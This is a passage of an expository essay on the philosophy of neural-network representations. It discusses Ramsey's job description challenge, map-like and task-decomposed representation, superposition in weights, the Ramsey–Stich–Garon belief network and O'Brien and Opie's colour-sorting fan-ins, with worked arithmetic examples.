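# Compositionality and decomposability of representations in neural networks

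## Algorithmic steps, maps, and what it means to use part of a representation

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network does some task well, such as naming the objects in photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes down how to do the task. The results of training are stored in the connection strengths, and researchers usually describe these strengths, or the patterns of activity they produce, as *representations* of things such as edges, faces, dates, or positions on a game board.

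A representation is *decomposable* if it can be split into parts that themselves represent something. It is *compositional* if what the whole represents depends on what the parts represent and how they are arranged. An ordinary sentence has both properties. Philosophers have long argued about whether anything inside a trained network has either. The dispute began when *connectionism*, the programme of explaining thought with neural networks, started to compete with the *classical* view of the mind as a program that manipulates symbols. The question now matters to engineers too, because they can correct a single fact in a language model, or find the part that handles a single task, only if the model can be split in some useful way.

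### Weights and activations

Three units are enough to show the machinery. Units A and B receive numbers from outside, and both connect to unit C. The connection from A has strength 2 and the connection from B has strength −1. These strengths are the network's *weights*. Unit C multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection and adds the results:

C = 2A − B

C is 5 when A is 3 and B is 1, and −2 when A is 1 and B is 4. The values at A, B and C are *activations*, which last for only one input, while the weights, 2 and −1, stay fixed unless the network is trained further. Large networks have billions of weights. They also apply a simple rule to each total, such as replacing negative totals with zero, which lets them compute things that a weighted sum alone cannot.

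Suppose the network tracks the money in the till at a village fair. A holds the number of tickets sold at £2 each, B the pounds paid out in prizes, and C the pounds left over. Philosophers call the 5 at C a *vehicle*, meaning the physical or numerical thing that represents something, and its *content* is that the till holds five pounds. The 5 is about money only because of where it sits and what people or other parts of the system do with it.

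The weight of 2 equals the ticket price, but it is debatable whether it represents the price. No unit receives the 2 as an input, and the weight only affects how C responds to tickets. A sceptic will say that the weight disposes the network to behave as though tickets cost £2, and that a disposition is not yet a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey has developed this disposition objection into a general theory of what counts as a representation.

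### The job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey complains that cognitive scientists now call almost any inner state with a causal role a representation. In the opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory* (Ramsey, 2007), he asks them to show how the state *functions* as one, which he calls the job description challenge. For example, a theorist who calls an organ a pump but can add only that it soaks up a chemical has described a sponge. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, restates the demand with kidneys. A physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood has to say what the word "representations" adds to the explanation, since nephrons and hormones already explain the filtering.

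The challenge is easy to confuse with the question of where content comes from, and Ramsey uses a compass to distinguish the two. The needle's position depends reliably on magnetic north, which explains why it carries information about north but not how it works as a representation. It works as one because a walker consults it to find a direction, and someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing about that use.

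A brain or a network has no walker inside it to consult the map, so a theorist must describe the consulting in mechanical terms. Ramsey sees two ways to get this wrong. One is to assume a small interpreter who understands the signs, which leaves that understanding unexplained. The other is to define representation so loosely that everything has it. He thinks the computer scientist Allen Newell makes the second mistake. On Newell's definition, X designates Y when a process takes X as input and then behaves in a way that depends on Y. Digestion takes in a cold beer and behaves in a way that depends on lunch, so the beer would designate the lunch.

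Ramsey offers no stricter definition of representation. He thinks the everyday notion is a loose cluster of ideas, and he accepts that classifying a given state is ultimately a judgment call about whether its role, once fully described, looks recognisably representational. Critics with different intuitions can therefore agree with him about every mechanism and still disagree about which states are representations, and several have.

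### Four notions of representation

Ramsey sorts representations by the job they supposedly do, which gives four notions. He accepts the task-decomposed and map-like notions and rejects the receptor and tacit ones.

A *task-decomposed* representation is the input or output of one step in an algorithm that divides a task into subtasks. For example, a machine can multiply by repeated addition. To compute 4 × 3, it starts with a total of 0 and a counter at 3. On each round, an adder takes in the total and the number 4 and returns their sum, and the counter drops by one. The total goes from 0 to 4 to 8 to 12, and the machine stops when the counter reaches 0. Physically, the adder just turns some electrical patterns into another. We have to take the patterns as standing for numbers to see it as adding, and to see the adding as a stage of multiplying. Grush (2008), in a review of Ramsey's book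 *Representation Reconsidered* that shares its title, gives this as the reason why the notion survives Ramsey's challenge: without the values, we can't see the component's role in the larger computation. Ramsey's term is "IO-representation", for input and output. He thinks the notion fits naturally in classical theories, which, as he writes in *Two notions of representation in the classical computational framework* (Ramsey, 2009), define a cognitive task partly by its inputs and outputs.

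Morgan is unconvinced. He argues in a long footnote that the point of breaking a clever capacity into stupider ones is to reach components that no longer deal with the subject matter of the original task, since otherwise the explanation still contains an interpreter. He is right about the lowest level of the machine, where a single logic gate in the adder handles binary digits and not the number twelve. But the running total is a number, just as the answer is. The task-decomposed reading therefore holds at the level of the algorithm's steps but not below it, which limits the notion without refuting it.

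A *map-like* representation has internal relations that mirror relations in its target, and a system uses it because of this match. Ramsey calls this an "S-representation"; other writers call it a "structural representation". For example, a visitor in a hotel room can work out from a street map that the library is behind the market, without having seen either, because the map's layout matches the town's. In Grush's account, this sort of reasoning with a model, away from the thing itself, justifies the notion.

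An *isomorphism* is a mapping between two structures that pairs their elements one to one, with none left over on either side, and preserves the relations among them. Street maps are looser, since they leave out sheds and merge ten houses into one grey block. Morgan therefore prefers *homomorphism*, which also preserves relations but lets many elements correspond to one and lets some go unmatched. Both kinds of match are easy to find, and neither is enough for representation. Morgan points out that the New York subway map might share its pattern of connections with some group of neurons in the reader's head, but it plainly doesn't represent them.

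Ramsey's main answer is that which match counts depends on what is being explained. If we want to explain how a rat finds its way home, then the rat's inner map is a map of the route home. Morgan objects that the map would then not have been definitely about anything until a scientist tried to explain the rat's behaviour. A better answer, which Morgan takes from the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, bases the extra conditions on the animal rather than the explanation. The inner structure must match the outer one, causal influence from outside must set up and maintain the match, and the inner structure must steer the animal's behaviour towards the thing it matches. The third condition matters a good deal for neural networks, because an observer can discover a pattern in a network that the network's later computations don't depend on.

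Under the *receptor* notion, a state represents a condition if it responds reliably to it, as a neuron does when it fires because an edge appears in view. Ramsey regards such a state as a relay switch. As Grush reports the argument, the same reasoning would imply that an immune response represents a disease. *Tacit representation and its problems* (Ramsey, 2009) concludes that cognitive scientists should abandon the receptor notion.

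*Tacit* representation is know-how that supposedly lies in a system's overall organisation, with no separate vehicle for each item known. Ramsey objects that all sorts of things have dispositions, and that talk of dispositions already explains whatever tacit representation was meant to explain.

Ramsey's rejection of the receptor and tacit notions has held up less well than his acceptance of task-decomposed and map-like representations. Piccinini, in *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, agrees that the tacit notion fails but thinks that task-decomposed and map-like representations need support from something like the receptor notion. Morgan goes further and argues that there is no difference between a receptor and a map-like representation when both are properly spelled out. He also defends tacit storage, noting that a symbol in an ordinary computer may be scattered across memory and count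 as one symbol only because of how the processor reads it.

Grush's objection to Ramsey is the most important one for neural networks. Ramsey assigns the good notions of representation to classical systems and the bad ones to connectionist systems. Grush replies that the kind of representation a system uses is a separate question from the kind of machine it is. He seems right, since nothing in the definition of a task-decomposed or map-like representation requires symbols. We have to look inside a given network to find out whether it has such representations.

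### Half a map

Map-like representations can have usable parts, just as task-decomposed ones do. If the street map is cut down the middle, the western half still maps the western half of the town, and a visitor who stays on that side doesn't need the other half.

Fodor's picture principle, from *The Revenge of the Given* (2007), is that the parts of a picture of something are pictures of parts of that thing. He took this to be the defining feature of pictures in general. He added that there is no privileged way to divide a picture, so it can be cut anywhere. A sentence, by contrast, has proper constituents, and a random string of words from the middle of one usually doesn't stand for anything.

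Camp, in *Thinking with Maps* (2007), stressed that maps combine a layout, as pictures do, with discrete symbols that recur, as words do. The symbol for a station can appear in many places on many maps, but a symbol cut out of its map means only "station" and gives no location. A region of a map has geographical content by itself, whereas a symbol has it only when placed on the map.

Other content isn't contained in any single region. Suppose the map's scale is 1 cm to 100 m, and the station and the school are on the same straight street, 2 cm and 10 cm from the left edge. They are 800 m apart. A cut 6 cm from that edge puts the station on one half and the school on the other, and neither half gives the distance.

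Blank space on a map is also informative, as Rescorla noted in *Predication and Cartographic Representation* (2009). On a map that marks every station, a spot without the symbol is a spot without a station. Cropping the map reduces the area it covers but leaves everything on it true, whereas erasing a station's symbol makes the map wrong about an area it still covers. Researchers who study neural networks often set part of a network to zero to see what stops working, a procedure called *ablation*. A zero may work like a blank on a map, because the rest of the network may treat it as a definite value.

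"Map-like" and "holistic" are different properties. A representation is holistic to the degree that its parts have no content apart from the whole. A single flag that by prior agreement means "the whole fleet is to turn back at dawn" is completely holistic but not map-like. The opposite case is Kelvin's tide predictor, a nineteenth-century machine of pulleys and levers, which Morgan borrows from the psychologist Kenneth Craik to show that a model can work like its target without looking like it. Each wheel contributes one regular rise and fall, such as the one due to the moon's twice-daily pull, and a cord adds them up. Each wheel therefore has its own content, and disconnecting it removes one component from the forecast for every day of the year. The machine can be decomposed into these tidal components, but not into parts that stand for the tides on particular days.

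### Three tests for using a part

Before asking whether a representation works in parts, we need to define a part. Here, a part is any portion or component of the vehicle that someone can isolate by a stated procedure. We then apply three tests to each part.

1. *Part reading.* A fixed rule gives the part a content of its own. The rule may use general conventions, such as a map's scale or a machine's number code, but needs no information about what the rest of the whole contains.
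2. *Separate effect.* If someone changes the part so that the rule gives it a different content, the system's behaviour changes as the new content requires wherever it depended on the old one, and stays the same elsewhere.
3. *Recombination.* If the part goes into a whole that it has never belonged to, it keeps its content there, and the system uses it accordingly.

Part reading is the weakest of these, because a clever observer can often find a reading that the system doesn't use. Separate effect guards against this by tying the content to what the system does, which is also the core of Ramsey's challenge.

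The multiplication routine passes easily. After two rounds of 4 × 3, the total is 8 and the counter is 1. Under the machine's number code, the pattern for 8 means eight whatever the counter holds, and its place in the routine makes it the *running total*. If we overwrite the 8 with a 9, the machine finishes with 13 instead of 12. If we change only the counter, from 1 to 2, the machine does one extra round and finishes with 16. The parts can also be recombined, since the adding step works just as well in a routine that totals a shopping bill, and the whole multiplication routine can be one step in a routine for powers.

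The street map's result is more mixed. Its regions pass part reading. For separate effect, consider a map of ten places, which fixes the 45 distances between pairs of them. Moving the station symbol by a centimetre changes at most nine of these distances, the ones that involve the station, and leaves the other 36 unchanged. This effect is wider than that of changing one number in the multiplication routine, but it is limited to the content that involves the station. For recombination, suppose we lay the western half of the map beside a sheet of the neighbouring town at the same scale. Streets that were 300 m apart on the western half still are. Distances across the join are new, and they are correct only if the sheets are in the right position relative to each other.

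So the map passes the test for relations within a part. For relations between two parts, a user needs to keep both parts and know how they fit together.

### Decomposable and compositional

That last condition shows how decomposability and compositionality differ. The station is 400 m from the cut on the western half, and the school is 400 m from it on the eastern half. Anyone who knows how the halves join can add these figures to get the 800 m between the station and the school. The content of the whole map depends on the halves and their arrangement, so the map is compositional as well as decomposable, even though neither half contains the full distance.

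A representation can also have one property without the other. A drawer of unrelated notes is trivially decomposable, since each note makes sense on its own, but it isn't an interesting case of composition because the order of the notes adds nothing. A harder case is a code that logicians use to pack several numbers into one, which stores the pair (3, 1) as 2³ × 3¹ = 24. What 24 encodes depends entirely on the 3, the 1 and their order, so the code is compositional. But neither digit of 24 stands for a member of the pair, and changing only the first member, to make (4, 1), changes both digits, giving 48.

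Factorisation decomposes the code, though cutting it into pieces does not. Dividing out the twos and threes recovers both members of the pair exactly, and multiplying the code by 2 raises the first member without changing the second. Decomposability always depends on which operations are available, so a failure to find parts may only mean that someone has used the wrong operation.

### Several items in the same weights

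The same thing happens in weights. The network with C = 2A − B from the ticket example can also serve as a memory for two items. It should return 1 for the input (1, 1) and 3 for the input (1, −1), and the weights 2 and −1 produce both answers.

Setting either weight to zero makes both answers wrong. Without the weight from A, the answers become −1 and 1, and without the weight from B, both become 2. Each weight therefore takes part in storing both items. This is *superposition*, the storage of several items in the same units or weights. It supports the separability objection, which holds that a network's knowledge is spread over all its weights, so that no weight or group of weights stands for any one item.

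But consider what the two weights add up from:

(2, −1) = (½, ½) + (1½, −1½)

With the weights (½, ½) alone, the network outputs 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the input (1, −1). With (1½, −1½) alone, it outputs 0 and 3. Subtracting (½, ½) from the full network's weights therefore removes one item and leaves the other intact. Adding (2, 2) to the full network's weights makes them 4 and 1, which changes the output for (1, 1) from 1 to 5 and keeps the output for (1, −1) at 3. These components, each spread over both weights, pass the test of separate effect that single weights fail here.

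The trick works neatly because the two input patterns are at right angles, meaning that their entry-by-entry products add up to zero. With only two input units, no third pattern can be at right angles to both. The input (1, 0), for instance, gets the answer 2, the average of the other answers, even if a different answer is wanted. Such interference is unavoidable in a network that stores more items than it has room for.

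Activations can also hold items in superposition. Researchers often treat a *feature*, a property that a network represents, as a direction in the space of its activations. Two units can carry three features along directions 120 degrees apart. A reading rule that ignores negative values recovers a feature perfectly if it is the only one present, but if two are present together, the rule recovers each at half its strength.

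Another difficulty is finding the right split. The weights (2, −1) are also the sum of (2, 0) and (0, −1), and of infinitely many other pairs, and it is impossible to tell from the two numbers alone which split matters. The useful one came from knowing in advance which inputs carried the items.

Ramsey could accept all of this arithmetic and still object. A clean split of the weights rebuts the charge that nothing in them is separable, but not the objection that they are only dispositions to give answers. Nothing so far shows that the two separable parts are more than dispositions.

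## Sixteen propositions stored in one set of weights

The separability and disposition objections grew out of a dispute about belief. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network to tell true sentences about animals from false ones, and argued that nothing inside it could count as one of its beliefs. They argued that if human memory works like this network, then beliefs as we ordinarily think of them do not exist, a position called *eliminativism*. They took no view on whether human memory does work this way, and they described their networks as tiny toys.

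### The network and its codes

Network A has 16 input units, one output unit and four *hidden* units between them. Every input unit connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to the output unit, which makes 64 + 4 = 68 weights. Each hidden unit and the output unit also has a *bias*, a fixed number added to its total, so training sets 73 numbers.

A proposition enters the network as a string of 16 ones and zeros, one for each input unit. The first eight digits give the animal and the last eight give the property. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. Numbering the input units from 1 to 16, the codes work out as follows:

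| Word | Input units switched on |
|---|---|
| dogs | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| cats | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| fish | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| scales | 11, 12 |
| fins | 13, 14 |
| gills | 15, 16 |
| fur | 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| paws | 11, 12, 15, 16 |
| legs | 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| fleas | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| eggs (second network only) | 9, 10, 13 |

The training set had ten true propositions, such as "Cats have paws" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". Back-propagation trained the network by repeatedly adjusting each weight in the direction that reduced the error. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in the training set.

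Ramsey and his co-authors then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". They found the differences between the two sets of weights "many and widespread", with no pattern that identified the added proposition.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so the same network can be written down in 24 ways that arrange the weights differently but give the same answers. Training also usually starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data seldom end with the same ones. The paper reports no second run on the original sixteen propositions, so we can't tell how much of the difference between A and B comes from adding the proposition about eggs.

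### Why no part is the belief

According to the authors, common sense treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and actions. They call this *propositional modularity*. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A person can also hold a belief without using it in a relevant inference. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one he used.

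Older models of memory respect this assumption. In a *semantic network*, a store in which each proposition has its own node with links to the concepts it involves, a modeller can delete one proposition and leave the others alone. A search can also finish without ever reaching "Cats have paws". The argument against Network A runs like this:

1. If beliefs are as common sense describes them, there is usually a fact about which stored belief produced a given answer.
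2. There can be such a fact only if each belief has its own state, which can be active while the others are idle.
3. Every answer from Network A draws on many weights, biases and hidden units at once, and each of these helps to store many propositions.
4. So no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur, and it makes no sense to ask whether that belief produced the answer "true".

A further argument concerns psychological laws. Indefinitely many networks could store "Dogs have fur", and Ramsey and colleagues say that these networks share no useful feature that connectionist theory can describe. "Believes that dogs have fur" would then be no better as a scientific category than a list of unrelated cases.

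Some critics disputed the argument's picture of common sense. Corbi, in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, attacks the conditional by rejecting the discrete characterisation it depends on. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, defends beliefs against the argument while accepting that everyday psychology is a theory about inner causes. Step 3 matters more, though, for whether networks have usable parts.

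One objection to step 3 is that the missing beliefs could be patterns of activity in the hidden units. When "Dogs have fur" enters Network A, the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other propositions produce other patterns. The paper replies that a belief, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, can last for years, whereas a pattern of activity disappears with the input that caused it. That is a good reason not to call the pattern a belief, but the pattern could still be a representation. The running total in a multiplication routine represents a number even though it lasts only until the next step.

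### Adding a fact by changing four weights

Another challenge was that the network might store its propositions separately in some way nobody had noticed. A word processor scatters the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence alone. The authors conceded that they had no argument to rule out separate storage in the network, and that discovering it would seriously undermine their case. They thought critics had to show that it was likely.

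The codes in their own paper go some way towards showing it. Input units 9 and 10 are off in all sixteen of the original propositions. A weight has no effect when the unit it comes from is at zero, so the eight weights from these two units play no part in any of the sixteen answers. "Fish have eggs" switches on both of them, along with unit 13. "Fish have fins" switches on 13 and 14. So, for each hidden unit, we can adjust the weight from unit 9 until

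(weight from 9) + (weight from 10) = (weight from 14)

"Fish have eggs" now sends every hidden unit exactly the same total as "Fish have fins", so the output is also the same, above 0.9. Changing four of Network A's 73 numbers has added the seventeenth proposition without changing the other sixteen answers.

The widespread differences in Network B therefore come from retraining the whole network and weren't needed to store the extra proposition. The edit also carries over to new combinations, since the network now outputs "false" for "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs", as it does for "Dogs have fins" and "Cats have fins". The four weights store something closer to "whatever has fins has eggs" than to a fact about fish.

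This case is lucky because two input units were idle and the code for eggs used them. If the code had used only units 11 to 16, no weights would have been free for the new proposition, and any change made to store it could have disturbed other answers.

The original sixteen propositions also have some structure. Every property that is true of fish switches on two units, while every property that is true of dogs and cats switches on four or six. One rule therefore gives all sixteen answers. A proposition about a fish is true if fewer than four property units are on, and a proposition about a dog or a cat is true if four or more are on. A network with only two hidden units can implement this rule. Let *n* be the number of property units that are on, and let *F* be 1 if the animal is a fish (input unit 3 is on) and 0 otherwise.

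- The mammal unit switches on if *n* − 10*F* is above 3.5.
- The fish unit switches on if 10*F* − *n* is above 6.5.

The output is "true" if either unit is on. This hand-built network gives the right answer for all five combinations of animal and property that the training set left out, including the cats' legs and scales. Without adjustment, it even gives "true" for "Fish have eggs", which has three property units on.

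Nobody has shown that Network A learned this rule, but the hand-built network shows that a network can have separable parts without having one for each proposition. It has no separate part for any of the sixteen propositions, so the authors could still deny that it has beliefs. But removing its fish unit makes its output "false" for every proposition about fish and doesn't change its answers about dogs and cats.

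The word "distributed" encourages the inference because it covers two arrangements. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023), a research note on the AI company's Transformer Circuits Thread, distinguishes them using coloured shapes. A compositional code has some units for colour and others for shape, so a reader can understand it one component at a time. A dense code represents every coloured shape with only four neurons, much as four binary digits can number sixteen unrelated things. Network A's input layer is compositional in this sense, because it represents "dogs" with the same four units whatever property the dogs are said to have.

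### The separability objection

Seven years after the network paper, Ramsey extended the attack from beliefs to representations in general. In *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* (1997), he argued that the usual reasons for calling hidden units and weights representations are inadequate, and that explanations of what networks do would lose nothing if theorists dropped the word. In the preface to *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey recalls that as a graduate student in San Diego in the 1980s he kept asking how a network's nodes and connections were supposed to function as representations, and that a common answer was a shrug and "what else could they be doing?"

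Ramsey's objection from separability concerns the popular comparison between a network's connection strengths and a conventional computer's program. The 1990 paper quotes the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky making this comparison. In a program, someone can point to the line that adds 4 to the running total. Ramsey argues that no weight in a network like A encodes a command or a step. The same weights take part in everything the network does, and he finds it hard to see how one physical condition could represent many distinct things at once.

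If he is right, the weights can't be task-decomposed representations, which need an identifiable state for each step.

A map-like reading is much easier to defend. The street map of ten places fixes 45 distances with only ten marks, so it represents them all without a separate mark for each. A map needs distinguishable elements, so that relations among them can mirror relations among places. A network's weights are distinguishable, but the fact that every weight takes part in many answers doesn't settle whether their arrangement mirrors anything.

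The philosopher Andy Clark replied to the 1990 argument at another level of description. He pointed to *cluster analysis*, which groups inputs that produce similar hidden activity in a network. In NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds, the analysis separated vowels from consonants, and networks with different weights produced similar groupings. This suggests that networks that have learned the same thing can share a describable feature.

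Ramsey answers that a cluster shows only that the hidden units respond similarly to similar inputs. We can call the clusters a scheme of representation only if we already assume that the hidden units represent something. He has a point. A cluster lets an observer read the hidden activity, which is enough for part reading. The clusters would pass the test of separate effect only if moving the activity from one cluster to another changed the output to match.

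Smolensky replied in 1995 that networks which store the same proposition do share well-defined properties, if we describe their weights together rather than one by one. This is easiest to see in a network with no hidden units, which outputs "true" when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds some threshold. For a given proposition, the combinations of weights that produce "true" all lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights. A different proposition generally has a different boundary. So two networks with quite different weights can both be on the "true" side for "Dogs have fur", and one network can be on the "true" side for one proposition but not for another.

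This precisely answers the complaint that such networks have nothing in common. However, being on the "true" side of the boundary just means that the network answers "true" when given the proposition. The geometry therefore describes only a disposition, though it does so exactly. Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires something stronger, a single inner state that is the common cause of a whole family of answers.

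### The disposition objection

A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water, but we don't say that it contains a representation of dissolving. In his chapter on tacit representation, Ramsey treats the "knowledge" stored in a network the same way, as a disposition rather than a representation.

Suppose one pocket calculator has multiplication built into its wiring, and another fetches instructions from a memory chip and carries them out one by one. Both would show 12 if someone typed 4 × 3, but only the second contains a stored rule that another part of it reads. A network's weights seem more like the wiring, because no unit takes them as inputs.

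In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book, Ramsey explains why he won't extend the word "representation" to cover wiring. If any architecture that causes a performance thereby encodes the system's know-how, he warns, an explanation of the mind without representations becomes "virtually inconceivable". But the claim that minds use representations was supposed to be one that research could refute.

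This objection is independent of the argument about parts, although the 1990 paper does not clearly separate the two. Some critics had suggested that a belief might be a disposition to produce a certain pattern of activity. The paper replied that in a network like A the disposition behind one response is inseparable from the disposition behind another, so nobody could say that one was active and the other idle. That reply depends on the dispositions being inseparable, but Ramsey's later objection would hold even if they were fully separable. For example, the four weights that we changed to add "Fish have eggs" hold a separable item, but he could still say that they merely dispose the network to answer "true".

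So the disposition objection applies to both task-decomposed and map-like readings until someone shows that the system uses the structure. For a task-decomposed reading, they must find a later step that takes the state as input. For a map-like reading, they must show that the system succeeds because the structure matches its target.

Ramsey's best example of a map-like representation shows how such a case could be made for weights. He imagines two driverless cars on a curved track with walls. The first has rods sticking out from its front bumper, and when a wall pushes a rod inwards, the car steers away. The second has a rudder that runs along a groove shaped like the track, and the rudder turns the front wheels. Ramsey counts the rods, which are receptors, as mere relays. He says the groove stands in for the track, as a map does, because the match in shape explains why the car turns in the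 right places.

But the groove is also a disposition. It makes the car turn left at some points and right at others, and nothing in the car reads it as data. So by Ramsey's own standard, a structure can be both a disposition and a representation. Like the groove, weights are fixed before each run and steer what happens during it. If their arrangement matched some structure in the network's task, and the network succeeded because of the match, Ramsey would have no principled reason to count the groove as a representation but not the weights. No one has shown such a match for Network A.

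Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, supports Grush's reply to Ramsey by noting that neuroscientists and connectionists also commonly explain an agent's success by the inner model it reasons with. Von Eckardt (2003), in *The explanatory need for mental representations in cognitive science*, answers the 1997 paper by distinguishing a possible explanation from a true one. A possible explanation never needs inner representations, whether the theory is connectionist or not. The true explanation quite likely does, but we can't establish that from the explanation's form alone. Her distinction fits Network A well, because we can predict all its outputs from the weighted sums without mentioning representation, whether or not the weights also mirror something about animals.

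Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, dispute both sides of Ramsey's contrast between classical and connectionist theories. They argue, among other things, that maps fail his challenge too. A map cut into squares and reassembled in the wrong order helps only someone who knows the code. They argue that an ordinary map also depends on a user, because what counts as a normal fit between map and town comes from a learned practice of map reading. This is plausible for paper maps but much less so for the groove. If we cut the groove into sections and shuffle them, the car hits the wall. The rudder determines which match matters, without anyone having to learn a practice.

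Their other argument is that weights can meet the standard set by maps. They say Ramsey's puzzle about many contents in one physical condition arises because he treats the entire set of weights as a single vehicle. They propose dividing the set into *fan-ins*, each consisting of all the weights that lead into one hidden unit. Different fan-ins are different physical conditions, so they can have different contents.

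In Network A this would give four vehicles of sixteen weights each. That is too few for sixteen propositions, and every proposition passes through all four anyway. Fan-ins can therefore help only if they represent something other than individual propositions, such as features of the domain that the propositions are about. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who made the proposal, defend this sort of view. In *How do connectionist networks compute?* (2005), they name Ramsey's 1997 paper as a source of the doubts they want to dispel, and they look for their answer in the weights of networks trained to sort colours.

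## A colour-sorting network whose weights resemble its inputs

A red card reflects much more light at long wavelengths than at short ones. A network that sorts coloured cards has to respond to such differences, so its weights are a good place to look for a map-like representation. O'Brien and Opie trained several such networks and concluded that the weights leading into a hidden unit can represent a typical colour.

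They wanted weights to represent something because, in their view, a process computes only if it involves representations whose contents shape its course. Digital computers qualify because people design their rules to respect what the symbols mean, and analog computers because they work with internal models that resemble their targets. For example, someone who plots a particle's speed against time can measure the area under the curve to find the distance it travelled.

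Most connectionists pointed to hidden activity as the representation in a network. O'Brien and Opie agree that hidden activity represents, but they point out that it can't guide the step that produces it, from the input layer to the hidden layer. The weights guide that step, so if they represent nothing, no content shapes it, and Ramsey would be right in his 1997 conclusion that networks are better described as dynamical systems than as computers.

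### Twenty networks with unrelated weights

O'Brien and Opie used a task that Laakso and Cottrell designed in 2000. It uses 523 reflectance spectra of cards from the *Munsell Book of Color*, a standard set for testing colour perception. Each spectrum consists of 61 numbers, which give the amount of light a card reflects at every fifth nanometre from 400 to 700. The network has 61 input units, three hidden units and five output units, one each for red, green, blue, yellow and purple. Laakso and Cottrell's version sorted more than 90% of the spectra correctly.

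In the networks that O'Brien and Opie trained on the same data, each colour had its own region of hidden activity. If we plot the activities of the three hidden units as a point in space, planes can separate the points for one colour from those for the others.

O'Brien and Opie trained 20 networks to nearly 100% accuracy and calculated the correlation between the first-layer weights of each of the 190 possible pairs. A correlation is 1 if two lists of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls, and 0 if there is no such tendency. The correlations were scattered around zero. They inferred that the networks' weights had no simple relation to each other, and so probably none to the colours either.

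That inference is premature because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, as it was in Network A, and O'Brien and Opie describe no attempt to match the units before comparing them. The signs are arbitrary too. With the usual S-shaped activation rule, we can reverse the sign of every weight into a hidden unit, along with its bias, and then adjust the output weights and biases so that no answer changes. A unit that was active for red cards is then active for everything else instead. Networks that start from random weights should arrive at both versions about equally often, so the correlations would average zero even if all 20 networks had learned the same three patterns. This weakness in the comparison helps O'Brien and Opie's later argument that the weights have an orderly relation to the colours.

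### Three colours and three templates

For their second experiment, they kept only about 25 spectra each for red, green and blue, and trained a series of networks with three hidden units. They plotted the 61 weights of each unit's fan-in in order of wavelength, beside the average spectrum of each colour. In the network they present as typical, one hidden unit's fan-in has much the same shape as the average red spectrum, and the other two resemble the average green and blue spectra.

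The resemblance must be between relations, since weights don't reflect light. When the average red card reflects more light at one wavelength than at another, the weight for the first wavelength tends to be larger. O'Brien and Opie call this *second-order resemblance*.

The mathematics of training gives a reason to expect this result. At each step, back-propagation adds a multiple of the current input spectrum to a fan-in or subtracts one from it, so a trained fan-in is its random starting values plus a weighted sum of the training spectra. If the red cards mostly added to the fan-in and the other cards mostly subtracted from it, it ends up shaped like the average red spectrum minus a mixture of the others. Training also supplies the causal link that Gallistel requires between a representation and the thing it matches.

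The published evidence for the resemblance is thin. O'Brien and Opie judged it by eye and give no measure of how close it is. They also chose a task with exactly as many colours as hidden units. The original task has five colours, so three hidden units can't provide a separate template for each. O'Brien and Opie show no fan-ins from the networks trained on that task, but they nevertheless believe their proposal applies to connectionist systems in general.

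### How the match drives the processing

A hidden unit's weighted sum is the *dot product* of the input and the fan-in. For inputs of the same overall size, this sum is largest when the input has the same shape as the fan-in.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Instead of 61 wavelengths, take four bands, ordered from the shortest wavelengths to the longest, and suppose that the average cards reflect these amounts of light:

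- red: (1, 1, 2, 4)
- green: (1, 4, 2, 1)
- blue: (4, 2, 1, 1)

If a unit's weights copy the average red card, its total is 1 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 22 for a red card, 13 for a green one and 12 for a blue one. The total separates red from green and blue, but a white card, (4, 4, 4, 4), gives 32 because the total also grows with the amount of light.

Subtracting 2 from every weight solves the problem. The weights become (−1, −1, 0, 2), and the differences between them stay the same. The white card now gives a total of 0. If we make green and blue units in the same way, with weights (−1, 2, 0, −1) and (2, 0, −1, −1), the totals are as follows:

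| Card | Red unit | Green unit | Blue unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 6 | −3 | −4 |
| green | −3 | 6 | −1 |
| blue | −4 | −1 | 6 |

If each unit replaces negative totals with zero, each card activates only the unit for its own colour, which leaves very little for the output layer to compute.

O'Brien and Opie think this answers Ramsey, writing that "representational content is in the driver's seat here." The fan-ins count as representations because they resemble the colours, and the same resemblance determines how strongly each hidden unit responds.

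A sceptic can rightly reply that the resemblance plays no causal role, since a unit computes a dot product whether or not its weights resemble anything. But the resemblance does explain why the network's answers are *right*. Ramsey counts the groove in his driverless car as a representation because its match with the track explains the car's success, so it is hard to see why a set of incoming weights that matches the average red card should not count as one too.

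This is a much better reply to the disposition objection than anyone could give for Network A, where nobody had found a match between the weights and the animals. O'Brien and Opie avoid the separability objection more than they answer it, since they offer templates and don't claim to have found weights that encode commands.

### Using one template without the others

Fan-ins pass the part-reading test because each weight stands for a wavelength, and its size relative to the other weights in the fan-in stands for how much light the typical card reflects at that wavelength. We can read the red fan-in this way without looking at the green or blue one.

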